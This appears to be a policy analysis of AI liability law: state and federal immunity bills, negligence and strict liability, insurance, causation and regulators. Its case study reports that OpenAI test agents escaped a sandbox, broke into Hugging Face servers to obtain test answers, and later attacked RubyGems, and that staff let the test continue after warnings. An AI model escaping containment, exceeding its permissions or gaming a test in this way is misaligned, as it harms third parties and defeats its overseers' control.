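California's silence on private lawsuits could matter because the state's unfair competition law lets people who have lost money sue a business over practices that break another statute. They can win only refunds and court orders, not damages.

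Legislators in both California and New York began with higher maximum penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

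The size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation was. A developer that follows a weak framework owes no penalty for breaking it, even if its model then causes a disaster. Penalties are also small for breaking a strong framework. In the worked example, skipping the extra testing saved $50 million, but even if the company's framework had promised that testing, the penalty for a first violation could not exceed $1 million. None of the three laws specifies whether skipping a test on five models is one violation or five.

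Most of the financial pressure on developers in these states therefore still comes from ordinary lawsuits. The new laws may make those lawsuits easier to win, because a victim can compare what the company did with what it published. New York's text preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm, which a defendant could normally argue anyway.

### How Illinois SB 3444 would have worked

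State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026. The text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is only six pages long. A developer sued over a disaster would have escaped liability if it met four conditions:

1. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, or its computing cost more than $100 million. Either was enough, and there was no revenue test.
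2. The disaster was a "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an act by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.
3. The developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
4. The developer had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at the time of release.

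The exceptions do not cover negligence, so the bill would have protected a negligent developer. In the worked example, even a court that knew about the $50 million precaution could not have held the developer liable for omitting it unless the omission was reckless. A company whose own staff had measured a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster might well be reckless if it released the model anyway. A company that had never measured the risk would be in a safer legal position, so the bill would have given developers a reason not to measure it.

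The threshold also means that a developer could face less liability when its AI does more harm. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network on its own and 99 patients died or were seriously injured, their families could sue the developer for negligence. With one more victim, all 100 families would lose that claim. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act also has a threshold of 100 deaths, but crossing it makes the developer's liability stricter. SB 3444 did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a long series of smaller harms might together have given the developer immunity.

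The safety protocol had to give a "high-level summary" of much the same subjects as an SB 315 framework, such as testing, danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. It also had to cover how the developer would watch for critical harm in models it ran itself, and how it decided that a new model needed further assessment.

The transparency report had to identify the model, summarize the test results and describe what the developer had done about any risks. The developer could redact both documents to protect trade secrets, security and "proprietary information". The bill did not require incident reports or an audit of either document.

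A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for the code of practice on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed that code in 2025. Another way to qualify was an agreement with a federal agency, which had to give the agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about its evaluations of public models. The developer had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that it had such an agreement. A false certification would have violated the Act, which contained no penalty.

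Three other clauses made the conditions easier to meet. A developer did not need to publish anything for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", so on a literal reading it could stop monitoring the model the day after release and stay immune. And a developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework counted as complying with the Illinois Act, so one that obeyed California's SB 53, which grants no immunity, might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything more.

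The whole Act, including the immunity, would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. No immunity would then have remained unless Congress had enacted its own.

### Immunity for professional tools and certified models

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a narrower federal liability shield in June 2025. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, would give developers civil immunity when professionals use their systems to serve clients. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), she argues that doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers should check an AI system's output and answer for the advice they give. She denies that the bill provides blanket immunity.

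To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025). The first, a model card, covers matters such as the system's training data, intended uses, performance and known limitations. The second, a model specification, sets out how the developer intends the system to behave. The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The developer would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant type of failure, according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*. The bill's protection would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or misrepresentation.

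The RISE Act usually leaves the victim with somebody to sue. If a diagnostic system misses a tumor and the doctor carelessly relies on it, the patient can sue the doctor, who probably has insurance. Under SB 3444, the remaining defendant might be a terrorist in hiding, or there might be none if the model acted alone. But even under the RISE Act, a doctor who checked the system's answer as carefully as any doctor could is not negligent, so if the fault lay in the software, the patient might recover nothing from either the doctor or the developer.

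California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally tied immunity to an outside inspection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm from any model or application certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated. This was better for the public than immunity for publishing a document, because someone other than the developer would have had to approve the model. But if a certifier made a mistake, the victim would have borne the loss.

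A later version replaced the immunity with a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care (BillTrack50, 2025). A court would have assumed the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Victims who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would mainly have given the certificate more weight as evidence.

A committee held the bill back in May 2025. By January 2026 McNerney had amended it to create a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, sponsored the bill. Both chambers passed a further version on 30 August 2026, by 67 votes to 6 and 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records the governor's approval on 9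 September, under the title "Independent verification organizations".

### Leaving it to the courts

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, drafted a federal statute that relies on judges. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) grants no immunity and declares that the common law's duty of reasonable care suits a fast-changing technology better than fixed regulations or licensing.

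In any common-law case about harm from AI, Ball would tell courts to consider how the developer distributed the model, for instance as a download or through its own website, and whether anybody had "material control". Material control means both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the situation that caused the harm. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would usually have it, but a company that published a model's weights would not have it over a copy on a stranger's computer. Ball's draft creates no new defense or presumption and leaves the burden of proof where it is, so a judge could consider both facts and still find the developer liable.

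The draft would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which they would stop training or deploying a model. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this requirement. For three years, states could not place new duties on developers concerning pricing algorithms, discrimination, mental health or disclosure. Disclosure includes safety assessments, so this ban might override parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. General state law, including injury law, would still apply.

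People who would leave AI liability to existing law can argue that courts adapted liability law to the car without new legislation. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a man injured by a defective wheel sue the manufacturer, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Similarly, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to pursue product liability claims over a chatbot.

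Courts develop liability law by deciding cases, though, and those cases arise only after someone has been harmed. General strict liability for defective products arrived only in the 1960s, about half a century after *MacPherson*, when courts had already seen a great many accidents. If AI catastrophes are rare and very large, the first case might reach a court only after the harm that the law was supposed to prevent. Many suits also end in private settlements, which set no precedent.

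### Arguments for protecting developers

Nobody has established what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and companies may hold back useful products if they cannot tell what a court will expect. In the worked example, a careful developer made a $10 million profit from the release and, under a perfect negligence rule, owed nothing for the remaining $20 million of expected harm. But if courts would wrongly find the developer careless in more than half of such accidents, its expected damages would exceed $10 million and it would cancel the release. Cancelling would be a loss if the model was worth far more to its users than they paid.

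This argument supports the RISE Act better than SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability only for rare disasters and left them just as uncertain about their liability for all smaller harms. A legislature could also remove the uncertainty by listing the precautions that count as reasonable care, but only if somebody knows which precautions work. Weil argues for strict liability on the premise that nobody has this knowledge.

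Industry groups also argue against treating AI as a product. Cutinello reports that Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association told Illinois legislators that the technology constantly changes and responds to what people type. She also argued that liability for the ideas an AI system produces would violate the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The constitutional argument is weaker still for an agent that breaks into a computer, since hacking does not normally express ideas.

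Another argument is that the blame belongs to the person who misuses a model, such as a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent. People do not usually sue a truck's manufacturer after somebody drives the truck into a crowd. Under existing law, a crime by somebody else can already relieve a defendant of liability, especially if the defendant had no reason to expect it. California's AB 316 still lets defendants make that argument, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*.

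But a person who knowingly helps a murderer is also guilty. Florida prosecutors are investigating whether ChatGPT helped a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The state's attorney general said his office would bring murder charges against a person who had given the same answers. A model is not a person, and its developer may have known nothing about the conversation, so the comparison does not settle who should pay. The misuse argument also cannot justify the half of SB 3444 that covered models acting without meaningful human intervention, because in those cases there may be no one who misused the model.

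Developers of open-weight models have a stronger claim to special treatment. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot monitor how they use it, add a safeguard or take it back, and it would be unreasonable to blame the developer for failing to monitor them. But the developer decided what to train the model on and whether to publish the weights, knowing that publication could not be undone. Ball's draft lets a court judge those decisions separately, because lack of control after release is only one of the facts to consider. SB 3444 would have given open-weight developers the same immunity as other developers.

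Supporters of immunity can also argue, with good evidence, that juries judge badly after the fact. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told a second group that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About a quarter of the first group thought the precaution was worth taking, while more than half of the second group thought the city had been negligent. A jury that has just heard about 100 deaths may likewise find the warning signs more obvious than they were.

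Hindsight is a bigger problem for negligence than for strict liability. SB 3444 would not have removed the problem, because a jury would still have had to decide after a disaster whether the developer had been reckless, and hindsight can affect that judgment too.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from recording safety problems or testing for them. An engineer's memo about a dangerous test result could become the main exhibit against the company, so a cautious lawyer might advise against the memo, or against the test. Immunity would remove most of that fear, but a narrower protection could also remove much of it. Federal law lets hospitals share reports of medical errors with safety organizations and keeps most of those reports out of court, while patients can still sue over the error itself. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois offer part of this protection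 by exempting incident reports from public records requests.

### Publishing a plan and preventing harm

The main objection to SB 3444 is that it offered developers protection from liability for writing a safety protocol, even a weak one. The bill listed the subjects a protocol had to cover but left the content to the developer. A company could have complied with a protocol that said only that it ran a few short tests, that its thresholds were under review and that it might take "appropriate" action. Anthropic, which opposed the bill, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement to CBS News.

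The requirement to follow the protocol did have some value. A developer that broke its protocol before release could have lost its immunity in a case worth billions, far more than any penalty under SB 315. That would have given developers a strong reason to follow their protocols, but an equally strong reason to promise very little in them, because a vague protocol would have left victims' lawyers with almost no breaches to allege.

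The public would also have gained little information in exchange, because developers in California already have to publish similar documents without receiving immunity, and those in New York and Illinois soon will have to.

The nuclear industry gave much more in exchange for limited liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps how much operators of American nuclear plants can owe after an accident. In return, operators must buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site, and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that, for a combined total of about $16 billion. After a serious accident, they also give up the defense that they were not at fault. Plants need a federal license, and federal inspectors work on site. PPC Land (2026) reports that insurance pools set up under the Act paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at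 Three Mile Island in 1979.

Under Price-Anderson, victims of a nuclear accident can claim from a large fund without proving carelessness. Under SB 3444, victims of an AI disaster would have had no such fund, and would have had to prove recklessness or a failure to meet the publication conditions. Losses above Price-Anderson's limit fall on the victims unless Congress pays, but the industry pays for the first $16 billion.

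Weil doubts that lawmakers could copy the nuclear arrangement for AI. He told Politico that scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but that there is no such agreement about AI. He argued that if the government covered the worst losses without comparable regulation, it would be giving up on reducing the risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, partly because this would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

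### What became of SB 3444

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the bill, told Wired that the group had polled people in Illinois "asking whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability". He said that 90% were opposed. PPC Land's account of the poll gives neither the sample size nor the full question. As Wisor described it, the question was also broader than the bill, because it left out the bill's conditions and its limit to very large harms. If it had included them, fewer people might have been opposed, though a majority probably still wouldn't have been in favor.

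Cunningham soon retreated, writing to Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief and that Illinois would continue to hold companies responsible for negligence, PPC Land reports. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI, which had testified for the bill, told the state Senate in May that it did not support the safe harbor.

The Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows no vote on the bill. Its status had not changed by July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Pritzker signed SB 315 that month. SB 3444 will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, unless legislators pass it first.

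## What the liability dispute turns on

SB 3444 failed in Illinois, but the disagreement behind it remains. People who want developers to pay for harm assume that developers have the money, that victims can show whose model caused the harm, and that the threat of lawsuits will not stop too many useful products. These assumptions are reasonable for a harm like the Hugging Face break-in but much weaker for the catastrophes that frontier AI bills target.

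### Whether a developer could pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this affects safety. In his example, a person with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that would cost $100,000 than one that would cost $30,000.

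In the worked example from the case for liability, a $50 million precaution cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. A start-up worth $200 million that faced this choice under strict liability could lose no more than its full value, so the precaution would reduce its expected loss by 0.8% of $200 million, or $1.6 million. It would not spend $50 million for that. The precaution would pay for itself only for a developer with at least about $6.25 billion at stake.

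Under a negligence rule, the figure falls to $5 billion if the court can tell that the precaution was available, because a careful developer then owes nothing. Shavell proves more generally that a shortage of assets weakens the incentive to take care, but less so under negligence than under strict liability. This is a problem for supporters of strict liability, although negligence loses its advantage when courts cannot recognize the missing precaution, which is the case that worries Weil.

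Anthropic is far above both figures. It sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

| Developer | Most it could lose | Share of a $10 billion harm | Share of a $10 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $200 million | 2% | 0.002% |
| Anthropic, counting only the share sale | $81 billion | All of it | 0.8% |
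| Anthropic, counting its whole market value | $1.75 trillion | All of it | 17.5% |

The company's market value is a fair measure of what shareholders stand to lose, so it matters for deterrence. Victims would probably collect much less, because most of that value reflects expected future profits, and investors would quickly lower their expectations if the company's model had just caused a catastrophe.

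A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. If it borrows against its assets, secured lenders collect before accident victims do. It can put its riskiest research in a subsidiary that owns very little, and American courts are reluctant to make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts.

Shavell considers several remedies besides insurance. A legislature could require a minimum level of assets, but this would shut out companies that can pay for the harm they are likely to cause but not for the worst harm they might cause. It could also extend liability to richer parties that have some control over the developer, perhaps a major investor or cloud provider. The ARCH Act instead exempts cloud providers. The threat of prison can deter people who have little money to lose, though imprisonment is expensive for society.

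### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil suggests requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance from the time they first use a model internally, or earlier. Developers would then have to pay regular premiums instead of facing a rare loss too large for them to cover. If the start-up had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. The start-up would then spend $50 million on the precaution to save $80 million in premiums, if it could afford to release the model at all.

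This works only if the insurer can check the precaution. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the start-up will skip the precaution and save its $50 million. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then make the risk worse, because an uninsured company at least has its own assets to lose. He thought an insurer could easily verify that a nuclear plant had installed a safety device, but might not know how well the operator trained its staff. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that a developer had paid for an outside test, but could hardly tell whether the engineers on call took alarms seriously.

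At the October panel that Keith reported on, experts said AI risks would be hard to price because the technology changes fast and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. An insurer collects premiums from many customers and relies on paying only a few of them at a time, so a flaw common to every model could ruin it. The size of potential losses is also a problem, because the entire American property and casualty industry has a surplus of roughly $1 trillion to cover unexpected claims of every kind, including hurricanes.

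Insurers have been cautious so far. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Specialist insurers sell separate cover for AI errors, often to businesses that use models. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 3% of a $10 billion harm.

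Audited accounts and insurance policy limits would show how much each developer could pay today. Premiums would be more informative, because a large discount for adopting a particular safeguard would be good evidence that insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones.

The nuclear liability system makes the whole industry contribute, so compensation doesn't depend on one company's ability to pay. Most of the $16 billion available under the Price-Anderson Act would come from the owners of about 95 reactors, at around $165 million per reactor. Eight frontier developers would have to pay $2 billion each to raise the same sum, which the largest could afford. A pool also gives each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

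However, $16 billion is small compared with the cost of the worst nuclear accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion. Japan had not capped the operator's liability, but the operator could not pay, so the government had to finance the compensation and take control of the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

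A no-fault fund would compensate victims without determining who was at fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes such funds as a way to help the victims of AI agents quickly. They would do little to prevent harm unless riskier developers had to pay more into them, which would require someone to measure the risk, as an insurer would.

### Proving who caused the harm

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, a stranger retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and a criminal uses the altered copy to shut down a hospital. The attack would not have happened in this form without all three actors. American law allows a harm to have several causes, but the hospital must also show that the attack was a foreseeable enough result of what the developer did. Speakers at Keith's panel named open-source models modified by several people as one of the hard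 cases.

Juries can divide blame by percentage. Haykel cites *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), the first case in which an American jury held Tesla liable for a crash involving Autopilot. The driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone, and the jury assigned him two thirds of the fault and Tesla one third.

The victim cares most about who pays when some of the wrongdoers can't. Say the hospital loses $100 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the criminal, 20% to the stranger and 10% to the developer. If the criminal is broke and nobody can find the stranger, the hospital collects $10 million from the developer in a state where each defendant owes only its own share, and the full $100 million in a state where any defendant can be liable for the whole loss. The ARCH Act would make frontier developers liable for the whole harm, and that clause may help victims as much as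 strict liability would.

Victims already tend to sue the developer alone. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman says a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued the company that made the tool but not the users, according to Stone's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Kierans and colleagues favor keeping developers responsible for misuse, noting that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operator's security was inadequate.

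Causation is hardest to prove when a model only helps with an attack. A victim must normally show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose 10 of every 100 attempted attacks succeed without a model's help and 15 succeed with it. Ten of those 15 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that any one of them depended on the model is a third, and the victim loses. If 25 succeed with the model's help, the chance is 60% and the victim can recover full damages. A developer whose model raises the risk by half might therefore never pay, while one whose model more than doubles it could pay for every successful attack, including those that would have succeeded without the model.

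Records of what the attacker asked the model could change the answer in a particular case. The best evidence on the general question would come from trials that give similar groups the same task, let only some of them use the model, and compare how often they succeed.

An agent that acts by itself raises the simpler problem of finding out whose it is. Weil recounts that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in and still could not identify the model. It learned whose model it was because OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Requiring agents to carry an identifying mark and developers to keep their logs would help victims more here than any change to the standard of fault.

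### Whether liability slows useful innovation

The best evidence that liability can do serious damage comes from medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants containing a DuPont polymer began to fail. Vitek, the leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which could pay damages. Around the same time, recipients of silicone breast implants sued silicone suppliers. Large suppliers of both materials then began to withdraw from the entire implant business.

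Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on products that nobody had complained about. The two groups had followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that patients' fear of implants did not by itself cause the decline. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more a year, before counting any injuries avoided.

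In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began to recover four to five years later.

Lawsuits against the makers themselves seem to do less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the same category to regulators. The fall did not spread to other categories and ended soon after the lawsuit did. The firms' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer. An earlier study by the same economists found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to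 want safer devices.

AI companies differ in which of these cases they resemble. DuPont sold a raw material for implants, did not design them, and earned so little from those sales that it could easily stop. A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer is in a similar position. A frontier developer designs the model and earns most of its money from it, which puts it closer to the 45 device firms. It could still refuse to serve hospitals or other risky customers, and a company that gives away model weights has little revenue to lose by stopping. The implant studies therefore support exempting suppliers and perhaps giving open-weight developers some protection, but not giving companies like OpenAI general immunity.

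None of this is evidence about AI itself. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will provide some once it applies, because researchers could then check whether developers delay or withhold more AI products in Europe than elsewhere. Separating the directive's effect from that of the EU AI Act will be difficult because both apply in the same market.

### Shavell's four conditions

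Lawsuits and safety rules are alternative ways to control the same risk. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four conditions that determine which works better.

| Condition | Liability works better when | Catastrophic AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risk better than officials do | Developers know their own models best, but nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe well |
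| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm it might cause | No developer could pay for the largest harms |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can find out who harmed them, and sue | Victims may not learn whose model was involved, or may be unable to prove its contribution |
| Administrative cost | Occasional lawsuits cost less than constant supervision | Lawsuits should be rare, but there are also few developers to supervise |

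The best argument for liability is that developers know more about the dangers of their systems than officials do. OpenAI's staff saw its agents misbehaving weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when no official could have known. But officials may know more about some dangers, such as biological weapons, because they have classified information and can compare several companies.

Higher damages could in theory offset a developer's chance of escaping suit. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives a formula for this. If a company has to pay in only a fraction *q* of the cases in which it causes harm, courts should multiply the damages by 1/*q*. If victims trace the developer one time in four, it should pay $40 million for a $10 million harm. The formula fails for catastrophes because the developer could not pay even the original damages.

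That chance already exists with AI agents. Dickinson Wright describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, that independent researchers only later linked to OpenAI's agents.

Lawsuits are expensive when they happen. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Regulation costs money every year even if nothing goes wrong, but with so few frontier developers the total could be modest.

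For catastrophes, the possibilities that a developer can't pay for the harm or will escape suit are strong reasons to regulate. For smaller harms that a developer can pay for, liability is attractive because the developer knows more about the risks than regulators do. A legislature can use both. Shavell's later paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that combining them is generally best, because officials set imperfect rules and companies do not always pay for the harm they cause.

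Supporters of immunity could reply that liability and regulation should not simply add up. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show that if courts make mistakes, unpredictable lawsuits discourage activity that benefits society. They conclude that a company that meets a safety standard should be exempt from liability in some situations and pay lower damages in others. In their theory, however, society sets the standard after gathering information about how risky each company is. SB 3444 let the company write its own safety protocol, so a court could have learned very little about the risk from the company's compliance.

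Experience would provide better evidence on these conditions. If government testers regularly found dangers that developers had missed, the argument from knowledge would weaken. A public count of AI incidents that included how often victims identified the developer and received compensation would give a rough value for *q*.

### Who would owe what for the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

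The table uses an invented figure of $5 million for Hugging Face's cleanup cost and compares this with a worse accident in which the same agents do $2 billion of damage to a power grid.

| Rule | Hugging Face's $5 million | $2 billion of damage to a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI pays if Hugging Face proves carelessness and the court allows a claim for purely financial loss | OpenAI pays if the grid's owner proves carelessness |
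| Strict liability | OpenAI pays if the court classes the testing as abnormally dangerous | The same |
| Product liability | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Immunity like SB 3444's | No effect, because the harm is too small | OpenAI owes nothing if it meets the bill's conditions and was not reckless |

The negligence claim looks stronger now than at first. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Weil wrote that the company's precautions were "not obviously careless" and that relaxing the safeguards might have been reasonable, given the value of such tests. OpenAI published its technical report a month later. According to Axios, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff looked into the alarm and let the test continue. OpenAI now concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals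 could have led it to respond sooner. A jury would have to decide whether the staff missed something obvious or made a sensible judgment that turned out badly.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behavior may end up making OpenAI's defense for it. They are right about negligence claims, which depend on what managers and engineers decided, not on what the agents were trying to do.

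Under strict liability, the warnings would not matter. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that the activity was both dangerous and uncommon. OpenAI could argue that the activity is common because millions of people now use AI agents. Hugging Face could respond that hardly anyone tests agents for hacking with the safeguards reduced. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon. Hugging Face's case would be easier without that requirement.

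Another approach would treat the agent like an employee. Weil explains that if an OpenAI staff member had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an exercise, OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. Similarly, he says, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents resemble the bouncer at the door because they used unlawful means to do the job OpenAI had given them. The law does not yet apply this rule to software. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make the developer liable when an AI system does something a person could be sued for, provided that no user or intermediary intended it or was careless.

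Product law's focus on sales makes it hard to apply even to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that joined OpenAI's internal research model in the break-in, because no customer had bought the copies in the test. Immunity on SB 3444's terms would be hard to apply for a similar reason. Its conditions concern what a developer publishes and does before releasing a model, and a court would have to decide what they mean for a model that the developer never released. The developer might also lose the immunity in the power grid case if a jury thought that ignoring the warnings was reckless.

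In practice, OpenAI may never pay Hugging Face anything, because Hugging Face has shown little interest in suing. It reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, but its chief executive later said he saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company can avoid a lawsuit even when it has plenty of money and the victim knows who it is.

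*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a case that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, filed against OpenAI in California on 29 September. The group seeks a court order against unauthorized access and unfair business practices. It says that responding to the incident diverted its staff and resources, and alleges that people at OpenAI knew about the access or were willfully blind to it. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party.

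The group's allegation about knowledge and a negligence claim by Hugging Face would depend on much the same records of who approved the reduced safeguards, what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, and why they let the test continue. Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI, and several other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

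## The case for a dedicated government regulator

OpenAI's staff saw its agents going online without permission weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the company let the test continue. Courts can examine that decision only now that the damage has happened. Supporters of a dedicated regulator want a public body that would have heard about the first warning, with the expertise to understand it and the power to halt the test.

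The bodies in the bills range from a small office that mostly collects documents to a licensing authority. A regulator may hold any of five powers:

1. receiving reports from developers about their safety plans and incidents;
2. writing rules that developers must obey;
3. testing models, or sending inspectors to do so;
4. ordering a developer to correct a fault;
5. blocking a release, or stopping a model that is already running.

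The later powers depend on the earlier ones. An official who can block a release but cannot test the model has to rely on someone else's test results.

| Measure | Public body | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, early versions | Frontier Model Division | Receives yearly certifications and issues guidance |
| California SB 1047, final version | Board of Frontier Models | Approves rules on coverage and audits |
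| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Writes rules |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Reviews models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Orders a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency |
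| EU AI Act | AI Office | Tests models, orders corrections, and can restrict or recall a model |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Tests models, blocks unsafe ones, and can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approves each advanced model before release |

### Receiving reports and writing rules

Early versions of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in California, funded by fees on developers. Developers would have had to certify their compliance to the Division every year under penalty of perjury. The Division would have published summaries, issued guidance and advised the attorney general about possible violations, but it could not have ordered a company to do anything.

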